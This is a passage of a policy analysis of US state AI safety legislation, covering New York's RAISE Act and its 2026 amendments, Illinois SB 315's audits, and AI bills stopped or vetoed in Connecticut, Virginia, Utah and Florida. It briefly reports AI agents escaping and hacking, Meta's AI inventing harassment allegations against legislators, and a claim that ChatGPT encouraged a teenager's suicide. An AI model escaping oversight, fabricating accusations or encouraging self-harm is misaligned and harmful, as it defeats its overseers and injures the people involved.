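Both chambers passed the bill on 12 June 2025. *RTFB: The RAISE Act* gives the votes as 119–22 in the Assembly and 58–1 in the Senate. All 21 Republican senators who voted supported the bill, while Assembly Republicans split 24–22. An override takes 100 votes in the Assembly and 42 in the Senate, so both chambers would comfortably have had enough votes if members had voted the same way again.

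### How New York's governor gets six months

New York's constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, or 30 if the legislature has adjourned. But the period starts only when the legislature delivers the bill, and by long custom the legislature waits until the governor asks for it. MultiState cites a ban on non-compete agreements that lawmakers passed in June 2023. Hochul asked for the bill on 22 December and vetoed it.

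Before signing, the governor can also ask for a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the first. MultiState found that Hochul had used these more than any of her predecessors, on about one in seven of the bills sent to her. At that rate, about 120 of the 853 bills in 2025 would have been renegotiated.

No law requires legislators to pass the second bill. After Hochul signed the RAISE Act, they could have kept the original by doing nothing, because it was due to take effect 90 days later. No legislature has ever tried this, according to MultiState. A legislature that broke its promise would risk vetoes on the many other bills its members want signed each year, so the custom is probably about as strong as a legal requirement.

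The delay also gives lobbyists a second chance. In most states, a company that loses in both chambers has a few weeks to persuade the governor. In New York, AI companies had six months, and they knew the governor could rewrite the bill as well as reject it.

### The December rewrite

The legislature delivered the bill to Hochul in early December 2025. On 9 December, she sent back a "redline", a marked-up copy with her proposed changes. Two people who had read the redline told Lapowsky (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*) that it replaced the whole bill with the text of SB 53, with minimal changes. One of them described the message as "Take it or leave it." MultiState reported that Hochul had threatened to veto the bill unless she got the replacement.

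The two sides compromised within ten days, and Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December. The amending law that carried out the deal followed in March 2026.

| Provision | As passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
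| Distilled models | Covered if computing cost more than $5 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Release of models posing an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| What triggers a report | Evidence of increased risk of critical harm | In most cases, actual harm | In most cases, actual harm |
| Deadline for a report | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
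| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul objected in her approval memo that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). The criticism was fair for terms such as "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk". But it doesn't explain the smaller fines or the change from computing costs to revenue, since the sponsors' versions of those provisions already used exact numbers.

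The change to revenue matters most for start-ups. A company that had raised $3 billion, spent $500 million on training and earned $50 million would have had every duty under the original bill. Under the amended law, it would have to publish a basic report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. It would not face the law's main fines for failing to report an incident, because the amending law published by the New York State Senate lets the attorney general seek them only from large frontier developers. The original bill also let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to comply, but the amended penalty section mentions only fines.

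The sponsors got several changes to Hochul's proposal. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the 72-hour deadline, a duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and a requirement to describe safety measures in detail. Companies also have to explain how they "handle" risks, where the proposal used the word "approach."

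Their most important gain was probably a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which large developers pay for. The office can issue rules, a power that California's law does not give its agency, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The amending law lets the office consider requiring companies to report or publish more, such as what happened after an incident. It could therefore make reporting stricter without a new bill, but it could hardly use a power over disclosure to bring back the ban on releasing dangerous models.

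San Francisco Public Press calculated that the provisions New York took from SB 53 match California's wording by about 95 percent, and called the two laws nearly indistinguishable in effect. Similar wording doesn't establish similar effect, because the power to make rules takes up only a few lines. But the newspaper correctly identified the largest loss from the original bill, which required a company to report a theft of model weights that raised the risk of critical harm. The amended law, like SB 53, requires a report of a theft only after a death or injury.

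Hochul's opening offer was so close to SB 53 that it may have helped the sponsors bargain. The same large developers already had to comply with SB 53 in California, and one of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between the proposal and a veto. Legislators had almost nothing to lose by refusing the offer, so Hochul had to add something to get a deal. She also had reasons to avoid a veto. President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws a week earlier, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted, and Hochul presented the law as proof that New York would act where he would not.

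BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that the amending bill passed the Assembly on 11 March 2026 and that Hochul signed it on 27 March. The original act's 90-day waiting period had ended on 19 March. That stricter act, with its release ban and $30 million fines, therefore appears to have been in force for eight days before the amendment repealed it and moved the start date to January 2027.

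### Advertising and fundraisers

Opponents campaigned publicly against the RAISE Act. Lapowsky reported that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025. San Francisco Public Press reported that the group spent more than $100,000 on online advertisements in the last weeks before the deadline. The group also texted New Yorkers warnings that the bill would destroy jobs. Leading the Future, the super PAC that later spent millions against Bores's run for Congress, released its first advertisement attacking him in the week of the redline.

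One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that the super PAC had "scared" Hochul. The advertisement appeared the same week as the complete redraft, too late to have influenced it much. But Leading the Future's plans to oppose Bores had been public since November, so Hochul, who faced an election in 2026, already knew what the group might do.

Both sides also raised money for Hochul. In October, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000 for her re-election campaign. She raised money in San Francisco with help from the investor Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the president of the industry group Tech:NYC. David Dayen of *The American Prospect* reported that his sources suggested Hochul had put off acting on the bill so that she could collect from both camps. Her spokesperson said that donations had "no impact on government decisions". The bill's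 supporters gave her a substantial sum and still lost the release ban, so a simple exchange of money for policy would explain the outcome only if the industry had offered more. Nobody has published a total for the industry's fundraisers.

The match between what companies asked for and what they got is better evidence of influence. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that AI companies and start-ups had been urging changes to bring the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. Dayen reported that Tech:NYC wanted the same. Hochul's proposal may have gone further than Tech:NYC asked, since Lapowsky's sources said the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. Hochul might also have chosen SB 53 without any lobbying if she wanted the two largest Democratic states to have matching rules. The evidence that industry pressure weakened the law is therefore strong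 but circumstantial, and stronger for the choice of SB 53 as the base than for any particular cut.

The sponsors nevertheless called the result a victory. Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said that it had shown SB 53 to be "merely a first step". Their press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), listed the new office, the shorter deadline and the higher fines for repeat violations, but not the duties they had given up. In January, Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that he had failed to talk Hochul's office out of using the California model and would try again.

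### Illinois keeps the audits

Illinois legislators modelled SB 315 on the California and New York laws. Representative Daniel Didech and Senator Mary Edly-Allen, both Democrats, sponsored it. The Senate passed it 52–5 in May 2026, and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker wrote that evening that he looked forward to signing it, so the bill never faced the uncertainty that SB 1047 and the RAISE Act did. He signed it on 7 July.

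OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout. The American Innovators Network, which had campaigned against the RAISE Act, opposed it. TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, objected to the audits. Its representative told a committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Trade groups had made much the same argument in California.

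This time legislators kept the audits. Didech said that House legal staff and a working group on AI had found small specialists and large accounting firms that could do the work. Legislators then amended the bill to address complaints from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, an advocacy group that supported the audits. They defined who could act as an auditor and what an audit should cover, added protection for confidential information, and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028.

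Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the act, sets out how the audits work:

- The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.
- The developer must show the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can ban copying or note-taking.
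- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

The audit measures a company against the law and its own safety framework, so a developer could pass by perfectly following a weak plan. But the audit should catch a company that ignores its plan, and neither California's nor New York's law provides a regular way to do that. Both laws require a developer to say how it uses outside assessors but leave that use almost entirely up to the developer, which *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* criticizes in New York's case.

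Didech may have been too optimistic about the supply of auditors. Latham & Watkins expects the act's requirements to considerably limit the choice of auditors at first, because accounting firms may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may have no auditing experience. California's new system for certifying verification organizations could help ease this shortage before 2028.

Davis Wright Tremaine reports that SB 315 also makes regulating frontier models an exclusive state power, so Chicago, for example, could not add its own requirements. California's law also overrides local rules, while New York's does not mention them. The ban benefits developers, who would otherwise have to watch city councils as well as legislatures. Illinois cities seem unlikely to have written frontier safety laws anyway, so legislators gave up little by including it.

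Before supporting SB 315 in Illinois, OpenAI had supported another bill there, SB 3444, which would have limited AI developers' liability. SB 315 has no such limit. It creates no new right for private citizens to sue, but it leaves any existing grounds for a lawsuit in place. OpenAI's support for both bills makes sense if the company fears large damages awards more than the cost of publishing plans and paying auditors. Its support for SB 315 therefore doesn't suggest that it would accept a law like SB 1047, under which the state could have sued for damages.

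### Is the shared text a ceiling or a floor?

Three states now have largely the same law. One reading is that AI companies have set a low ceiling on state regulation. They weakened SB 53 in California, then urged New York to copy the result. Any state that tries to go further now faces the complaint that it is creating a patchwork of conflicting rules. Lapowsky compares this to the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws. She also notes that some have proposed SB 53 as the basis for a national standard. A federal law that copied it and overrode state laws would prevent states from going further.

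Copying also lets a governor take credit for regulating AI while requiring almost nothing new of the companies. A second copy of SB 53 mostly adds another attorney general who can enforce the same duties against the same companies, whereas a second state's privacy law protects people whom the first state's law does not reach.

SB 53 can also be read as a floor. A legislature that borrows a tested text doesn't have to argue again about which models to cover or what counts as a catastrophe, and companies that already comply have little reason to fight the borrowed parts. Sponsors can then concentrate on one or two additions. New York added a shorter deadline and an office that can make rules, and Illinois added audits and stronger whistleblower protections.

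Each addition also has effects outside the state that passed it. A developer will normally write one safety framework for all its customers. From 2027, it must also report a critical safety incident to New York within 72 hours if the model operates there, even if it trained the model in California, so California's 15-day limit will matter much less. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the combined laws a de facto national standard, and in practice that standard is the strictest version of each duty.

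Illinois's audit requirement is the best evidence that the shared text is not a firm ceiling on what states can pass. Legislators had removed this costly duty from both earlier bills, but it survived in Illinois. TechNet raised the familiar objection, and amendments answered part of it. All three states let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of state requirements, but Illinois accepts one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own.

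There may still be a limit on how strict state AI safety laws can be, even if it is higher than it looked in 2025. That limit may depend on what OpenAI and Anthropic will tolerate. Two of the leading frontier developers supported SB 315, so the case shows that a state can add a duty some large companies accept, but not that it can add one they all oppose. Illinois also did not revive SB 1047's strictest duties, and its fines only match New York's.

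Illinois also differs from the other two states in ways that could explain the result. None of the largest frontier developers has its headquarters there, so Pritzker had less to lose if companies disliked the law. Illinois also acted last, after developers had spent months complying with SB 53. The evidence for the floor would be much stronger if a state where AI companies employ many people passed a stricter law despite their united opposition.

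New York may provide such a test. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* describes a "RAISE Act 2.0" that Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright have introduced. State-licensed examiners would check developers, who would have to assess their risks every 90 days and report quarterly on how far they had automated AI research. Regulators could restrict some uses of computing power if they found serious risks, and fines would start at up to $1 million a day. In early November 2026, the bill was still in the Senate Rules Committee.

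Hochul seems more open to strict rules than she was in 2025. In September 2026, she appeared with Bores and Gounardes to announce the new office's first full-time employee and said the state could look into an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Her announcement followed the escapes and hacks by AI agents that Newsom cited that month. She has not committed to the new bill.

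### A near-unanimous bill that Hochul vetoed

On 20 November 2026, Hochul vetoed A 3411, a far simpler AI bill that would have required every generative AI system to display a notice that its output might be inaccurate. The bill did not address catastrophic harm, so it was not a safety bill in the sense used here. It was only 30 lines long, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026). The Senate had passed an earlier version 60–1 in March 2025, according to Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill* (2025), and both chambers approved the final bill almost unanimously a year later.

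Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that the sponsors, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, acted after Meta's AI system invented sexual harassment allegations against several legislators, including them. Hochul wrote that the bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". She argued that it would have covered artistic works that nobody takes as fact and might have violated federal free speech protections. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had made a similar constitutional argument. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied her.

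The duty would have cost AI companies very little. ChatGPT already shows such a warning, while Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had one only in its terms of service. Hochul vetoed the bill in 2026, though in 2025 she had signed a rewritten RAISE Act with fairly expensive duties. One likely reason is that the RAISE Act applies to a few developers, while the warning bill would have applied to anyone operating a generative AI system, which drew opposition from film and streaming companies.

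The constitutional objection is reasonable, since courts are often wary of laws that force people to add a message to expressive work. But an exemption for creative works might have addressed it, and chapter amendments are meant for such changes. Hochul had more than eight months after the bill passed to ask for an amendment. Perhaps her lawyers thought no exemption would be enough, or the two sides could not agree on the wording. Vanel said he had worked with the industry on flexible language and hoped to reach a compromise with her office in 2027.

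Four days after the veto, Hochul signed a five-year ban on toys that contain AI chatbots (Willard and Campbell, 2026, *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*). She had signed limits on companion chatbots for minors in October. Her record suggests that she will accept strict rules on AI when they protect children. In July, she imposed her own one-year moratorium on building large data centres, but by late November she had not acted on a stricter bill that the legislature had passed and technology companies strongly opposed. She has until the end of December 2026 to sign or veto it.

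## Connecticut, Virginia, Utah and Florida: bills that were stopped, and one that came back

In New York, Hochul bargained over the RAISE Act after both chambers had passed it. In Connecticut, Virginia, Utah and Florida, most of the failed AI bills never reached a governor. Youngkin vetoed one in Virginia. A House speaker, majority leader or committee chair stopped the others, usually after a governor or the White House had objected.

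Only Utah's HB 286 was an AI safety bill. Connecticut's SB 2 and Virginia's HB 2094 dealt with automated decisions, and Connecticut's SB 5 and Florida's SB 482 mixed several subjects. These cases are therefore better evidence about who can stop a bill than about how hard it is to regulate frontier developers.

### Connecticut, 2024 to 2026

Connecticut offers the best comparison over time because Senator James Maroney brought AI bills to Governor Lamont three years in a row while Democrats held both chambers. The 2024 version of SB 2 would have required developers, from July 2025, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Lamont's administration thought the bill was premature and wanted Congress or a group of states to handle the issue.

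According to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections*, House Speaker Matt Ritter warned Maroney that he was unlikely to call a vote unless Maroney dealt with the administration's complaints about the first seven sections. Maroney narrowed the bill, but not enough for Lamont, and the Senate passed it 24–12 along party lines.

Ritter could spare Lamont from openly threatening a veto, which the governor disliked doing, by leaving the bill off the calendar. But after the Senate vote, Ritter said he might call the bill for a vote unless the administration said outright that it would veto the bill. The session ended two weeks later, and Newsday (2024) reported that a veto threat had killed the bill.

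Ritter blocked SB 2, seemingly on Governor Lamont's behalf. He praised Maroney and said the House was "stuck between him and the governor". SB 2's 24 Senate votes were exactly the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Because Ritter never held a House vote, no House Democrat had to choose between Maroney and Lamont.

Maroney conceded much more in 2025. On the day of the Senate vote he removed the reference to algorithmic discrimination and exempted health care, according to CT Mirror (2025). Four Republicans co-sponsored the revisions, and the bill passed 32–4. Senator Gary Winfield voted for it but said it now had "a glaring hole". Lamont threatened a veto anyway, and Ritter again declined to call the bill.

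Lamont said he feared "a patchwork quilt of regulations" in which Connecticut's would be stricter than most. His chief innovation officer, Dan O'Keefe, told legislators that a state with 1 percent of the US population should not be among the first to regulate AI, CT Mirror reported. Maroney could not have met that objection by rewording the bill, because O'Keefe objected to its timing.

That same year, a new Connecticut privacy law, SB 1295, gave people the right to opt out of automated decisions about matters such as housing, insurance and jobs. So Lamont's administration could accept some protection of this kind. The difference may be that SB 1295 dealt with personal data, which companies already had to manage under privacy law, while SB 2 would have set up separate rules for AI.

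SB 5 finally passed in 2026. The Senate voted on it on 21 April and the House on 1 May, and Lamont signed it on 27 May, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's official bill history, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026).

| | SB 2, 2024 | SB 2, 2025 | SB 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate vote | 24–12 | 32–4 | 32–4 |
| House vote | None | None | 131–17 |
| Automated decisions | Reasonable care against discrimination | Disclosure, with the discrimination duty cut | Notices and other rules for employment only |
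| Support | Senate Democrats, Microsoft, IBM | Senate Democrats and seven Republicans | Both parties in both chambers, the attorney general, Lamont |
| Lamont's position | Too early, might hold back innovation | Feared a patchwork of state rules | Helped write it |

Lawmakers narrowed the bill's rules on automated decisions to employment and added subjects that SB 2 had not covered. Employers must now tell people when software plays a part in decisions about their jobs, and an employer accused of discrimination cannot use the software as a defence. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) lists a Senate amendment that dropped a "safe harbor" programme and added both limits on minors' use of social media and a pilot in which the state may approve up to five outside bodies to check compliance with its AI and privacy laws.

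One section of SB 5 protects frontier developers' employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting process by January 2027. The civil penalty is at most $1,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the attorney general's power to seek a court order matters more. The section's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than Illinois's. The definition covers help with weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes, but not a model that evades its developer's control.

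The coalition had also grown. Attorney General William Tong appeared with Maroney in the first days of the session and supported many of the ideas in SB 5, according to CT Mirror (2026). Several House Republicans said the new text dealt with many of their worries about small businesses.

The change in Lamont's own priorities was probably the most important factor. In earlier years he could accept current law and let SB 2 fail. In 2026 he asked for two bills, SB 86 and HB 5037, covering children's use of social media and chatbots and a regulatory "sandbox" in which companies could test products under lighter rules. Lawmakers put parts of both into SB 5, so vetoing Maroney's bill would have meant vetoing some of Lamont's own proposals. Kousser and Phillips found that governors are weak when they need a new law and legislators don't. Combining the proposals meant that both sides would lose something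 they wanted if the bill failed.

Lamont had also changed his mind about waiting for Congress, at least on regulating social media. "We can no longer wait for Washington, D.C.", he said in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026). The announcement names Lamont, Tong and Maroney as the law's joint authors.

The cuts to the text don't fully explain why Lamont signed SB 5, because he had threatened to veto the 2025 bill even after the discrimination duty was removed. The deal over his own proposals explains more. Two other circumstances may also have mattered. More states had passed AI laws by 2026, which weakened O'Keefe's argument about going first, and Connecticut was due to elect a governor that November. The signature also doesn't show that Lamont would accept a safety bill like SB 53, since SB 5 requires so little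 of frontier developers.

### Virginia's HB 2094

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094 in 2025, but Governor Youngkin vetoed it. The House passed the bill 51–47, the Senate passed it 21–19, and the House accepted the Senate's changes 52–46, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025). These margins were far short of the two-thirds needed for an override, and the House upheld the veto on 2 April.

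The bill had divided its natural supporters. Consumer privacy groups told senators in a 16 February letter that they would "oppose unless amended" (Electronic Privacy Information Center [EPIC], 2025). Andrews reported in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that EPIC complained of loopholes that would let companies decide the bill did not apply to them. Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia supported the amended version. The bill's sponsor, Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, said she had negotiated with interested groups for over a year and that each had got something.

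On 19 February, a day before the House gave its final approval, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to Youngkin asking him to veto the bill. It argued that the bill, unlike the state's data protection law, had no explicit relief for small businesses, and that legislators had not studied how far existing law already covered the harms in question.

Virginia Governor Youngkin wrote in his *Governor's Veto* (2025) that the bill's "rigid framework" would put an especially heavy burden on small firms without legal compliance departments, and that laws on discrimination, privacy and libel already protected consumers. He also claimed credit for 10,000 new start-ups and said the bill threatened that progress.

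The veto message contains no cost estimate, although commentators have linked one to it. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress, put the cost of compliance at $290 million in *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (Cardinal News, 2025), an opinion article urging a veto. The National Law Review reported nearly $30 million, crediting industry analysts. The smaller figure covers AI developers, while Kovacevich's covers all "AI stakeholders", so both could be right if companies that use AI would have paid most of the cost. Neither total shows what a typical small firm would have paid. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) estimates only the state's enforcement cost, $425,475 a year for two lawyers and a paralegal.

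Virginia's legislature seems to have passed HB 2094 without knowing whether Governor Youngkin would sign it. Andrews reported after the bill passed that Youngkin had not revealed his position, and Maldonado had said she was open to more changes. This evidence counts against a blame-game veto, one that a bill's sponsors expect and want, although HB 2094 was the most likely of the AI bills to have drawn one.

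### Small firms or lobbyists

Youngkin's worry about small firms had a basis in the bill. It exempted certain banks, insurers and health care entities, but it had no revenue threshold or small-business exemption, according to Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting “algorithmic discrimination”* (2025). *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the text as friendly to industry overall. Companies that followed recognised standards would have counted as compliant, and the bill excluded 19 types of system by default. But the bill put more duties on organisations using high-risk AI than on the developers selling it. The paper gives the example of a public school trying to follow a 50-page technical standard.

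Youngkin could have addressed that problem without a veto, because a Virginia governor may return a bill with proposed amendments. An exemption for small firms would have been an obvious one. His veto suggests that he wanted no law of this kind, even one that spared small firms, though he may also have believed his argument about them.

The overlap between the Chamber's letter and the veto message is weak evidence that the letter persuaded Youngkin. The two objections they share are standard arguments against state AI rules, and a governor who campaigned on business growth might have raised them anyway. The letter could have mattered more by assuring him that business groups would support a veto, but nothing in his message can confirm that.

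In Connecticut, the largest companies did not publicly back Lamont's objections. Connecticut Public reported that Microsoft and IBM supported SB 2 in 2024 and that Google had moved from opposition to neutrality. The Consumer Technology Association, whose members are mostly small or mid-sized companies, opposed it. Two years later, Lamont signed restrictions on social media platforms despite continued objections from the technology industry (Craven, 2026, *Gov. Lamont signs new protections for kids on social media*). His concern for business therefore looks sincere, but he applied it selectively, resisting rules that would fall on employers across the state and accepting rules that fell mainly on platforms based elsewhere.

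Opponents who argue that a frontier safety bill would hurt small firms have to claim that the harm is indirect, for instance through higher prices or fewer open models.

### Utah and the White House memo

Utah's HB 286 applied to large AI companies, so the cost to small firms was not the main issue. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wanted these companies to assess catastrophic risks and harms to children, publish safety and child-protection plans, and report safety incidents to the state's AI policy office. The bill also protected whistleblowers and set civil penalties, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). In arguing for the bill, Fiefia cited the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

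A House committee recommended the bill in late January. Axios' *Scoop* reported that White House officials then spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop it. A source familiar with the conversations said the officials offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable. On 12 February the White House sent its memo to the Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, although the bill was still in the House. The memo is one sentence long and gives no legal reason for opposing the bill.

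House Majority Leader Casey Snider then moved to "circle" the bill, which set it aside, and the House never held a final vote on it. Speaker Mike Schultz said that lawmakers would keep studying it and that he understood the administration's concerns, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*.

The memo may not have been what stopped the bill. KUER reported that HB 286 had been stuck since the beginning of February, more than a week before the memo's date. The White House began pressing Fiefia in private at roughly the same time, so those conversations may have stalled the bill before the memo made the opposition official. Utah's leaders could also have had their own doubts, but Schultz's remarks suggest the administration was responsible.

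The refusal to propose changes suggests an objection to any law on the subject, since an opponent who would accept a weaker bill has every reason to say what it should contain. Axios noted that HB 286 resembled California's SB 53, which David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had criticised for adding to a patchwork of state rules. If a Republican state had adopted similar duties, California's approach would have come closer to being a national standard, and no redrafting could have removed that problem.

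Utah's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted this justification because Sacks had pushed to loosen controls on selling Nvidia chips to China.

Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, said that AI regulation "should be left to the states". He gave the example of companies selling sexualised chatbots to children, which he contrasted with developing a model to compete with China. This argument supports the child-protection half of HB 286 better than the half on catastrophic risk, but it had no practical effect because the bill never reached him.

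The White House has no formal role in a state's lawmaking, so its opposition can stop a bill only if state leaders choose to act on it. Utah's Republican leaders did, but two months later Connecticut's Democratic leaders passed SB 5 despite White House objections. If this pattern holds elsewhere, federal pressure will stop AI safety bills mostly in states that the president's party governs.

AI companies that want a single set of national rules could gain more by persuading the White House than by lobbying in Utah, and the White House shares their objection to a patchwork of state laws. But the accounts of HB 286 do not show that any company asked for the memo.

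### Florida's speaker and the governor's own bill

Governor Ron DeSantis wanted SB 482, Florida's AI Bill of Rights, but House Speaker Daniel Perez kept it off the floor. Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure* grouped the bill with Utah's and said the administration had reportedly opposed it. The evidence of federal influence is weaker than in Utah because Perez may already have agreed with the White House position he cited.

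In Connecticut, the speaker held back a bill that Governor Lamont disliked but was willing to call one for a vote as soon as Lamont agreed to it. In Florida, Speaker Perez held back a bill that Governor DeSantis had made a priority. A governor's support is therefore no substitute for a speaker's. DeSantis could promise to sign the bill, but Perez did not need a new law because he could accept the current one. Lamont also could not pass his proposals alone in 2026, and he overcame this by joining them to a bill that Senate leaders had wanted for years.

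### Virginia in 2026

In 2026 Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, replaced Governor Youngkin, who had vetoed HB 2094, and her party still controlled the legislature. Yet Democrats tabled or killed more than a dozen AI bills that session, Pluribus News reported, partly because they feared losing federal broadband money under President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws.

Delegate Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs the House technology committee, effectively decided which bills survived. According to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026), he required that an AI bill not conflict with the state's data protection law, not cost the state much and not endanger broadband funding. His committee postponed bills from both parties on chatbots and children, as well as one that would have made health insurers disclose how they use AI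 to decide claims. The Senate had already passed a chatbot bill.

In February, Hayes said more than $800 million was at risk, according to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026). In May he told Radio IQ it was $1.48 billion, close to the state's whole allocation. The lower figure is probably more realistic, because the order threatened only the money left after states had paid for internet connections.

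Maldonado had expected her chatbot bill to be safe because Trump's order left child safety to the states. Then the White House sent Utah a memo opposing its bill, which also dealt with child safety, and she cited that warning as a reason for the House's caution. The memo may therefore have influenced legislators in her state, which had not received one.

Some Democrats doubted that the money was the real reason. Senator Saddam Salim, who sponsored the insurance bill, told VPM News in February that the concerns were real. But he later told Cardinal News that the order was a "smoke screen" for legislators who were moving too slowly, and that he did not believe his bills would have affected the funds. Hayes gave a second reason, that many of the bills were premature and technically unsound. Like O'Keefe in Connecticut, he also said that a state need not be first.

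The broadband threat was probably a real reason, because Hayes gave up part of his own bill over it. Spanberger's office also mentioned the funding, along with its aim of making Virginia the top state for business. But a chair who already thinks a bill is weak will more easily accept a federal threat as a reason to stop it, and the two reasons can't be separated for the bills he disliked.

The belief that Virginia enacted an AI audit law comes from Hayes's bill. The Senate version, as introduced, would have let a state agency license independent verification organizations to assess whether AI systems met standards for preventing injury and property damage, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *VITA; artificial intelligence, framework, independent verification organizations* (2026). Radio IQ's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026) compared the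 idea to Better Business Bureau certification. Hayes told the station he turned the bill into a study because of the president's order.

The enacted text, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), directs a legislative commission to examine whether such a system is feasible, including how to measure risk, what other states do and whether a state agency could run a licensing scheme. It does not license anyone or require audits. Fathom (2026), a group that promotes independent verification, called it "landmark" legislation, but the votes it reported, 84–14 and 40–0, were for a study. Five months after Spanberger signed the act, California enacted a certification system for the same kind of organisation, although Trump's order applied there too.

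Legislators also voted unanimously for an AI safety advisory board and for programmes against AI fraud. Cardinal News does not describe either as placing duties on AI companies. The commission's report on verification was due on 1 November 2026, ahead of the 2027 session, when legislators can take up the postponed bills again. Hayes has promised rules on chatbots and children for that session.

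## What happens to the laws after signing

Six of the 11 AI bills on the survival scale became law, but one of them, Colorado's SB 24-205, never took effect. Legislators replaced it two years after the governor signed it, while an AI company and the federal government were suing to block it. The other five laws face some of the same pressures. They also depend on officials, auditors and company staff to carry them out, and much of that work happens out of public view.

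### How long laws last

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found that Congress often restructures, cuts or ends federal programmes after they are created. The study covered all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Congress was most likely to make these changes when its party make-up differed a lot from that of the Congress that had created the programme. Lewis (2002) found a similar pattern among federal agencies. Of those established after 1946, 62 percent had ended by 1997, and the risk of termination rose when an agency's opponents gained power.

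*Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, examines what happens to major policy changes after enactment. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade, when each has a 4 to 5 percent chance per year of changing form or ending. Over ten years, that amounts to a 34 to 40 percent chance. At the same rate, fewer than one programme in ten would change form or end within two years, as Colorado's law did.

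Those figures describe federal programmes, many of which pay money to people who would notice losing it. Patashnik and Zelizer give Medicare as the classic success. President Johnson was confident that older people would mobilise to protect their new health benefits, and the programme has been politically secure ever since. People whose lives are saved by a frontier safety law will never know it, so these laws lack a natural group of defenders. Auditors who earn fees from a law might defend it, and so might developers that have already paid to comply and want their rivals to do the same. But neither group has much reason to care until the duties begin, so a long delay before a law takes effect makes it easier to undo.

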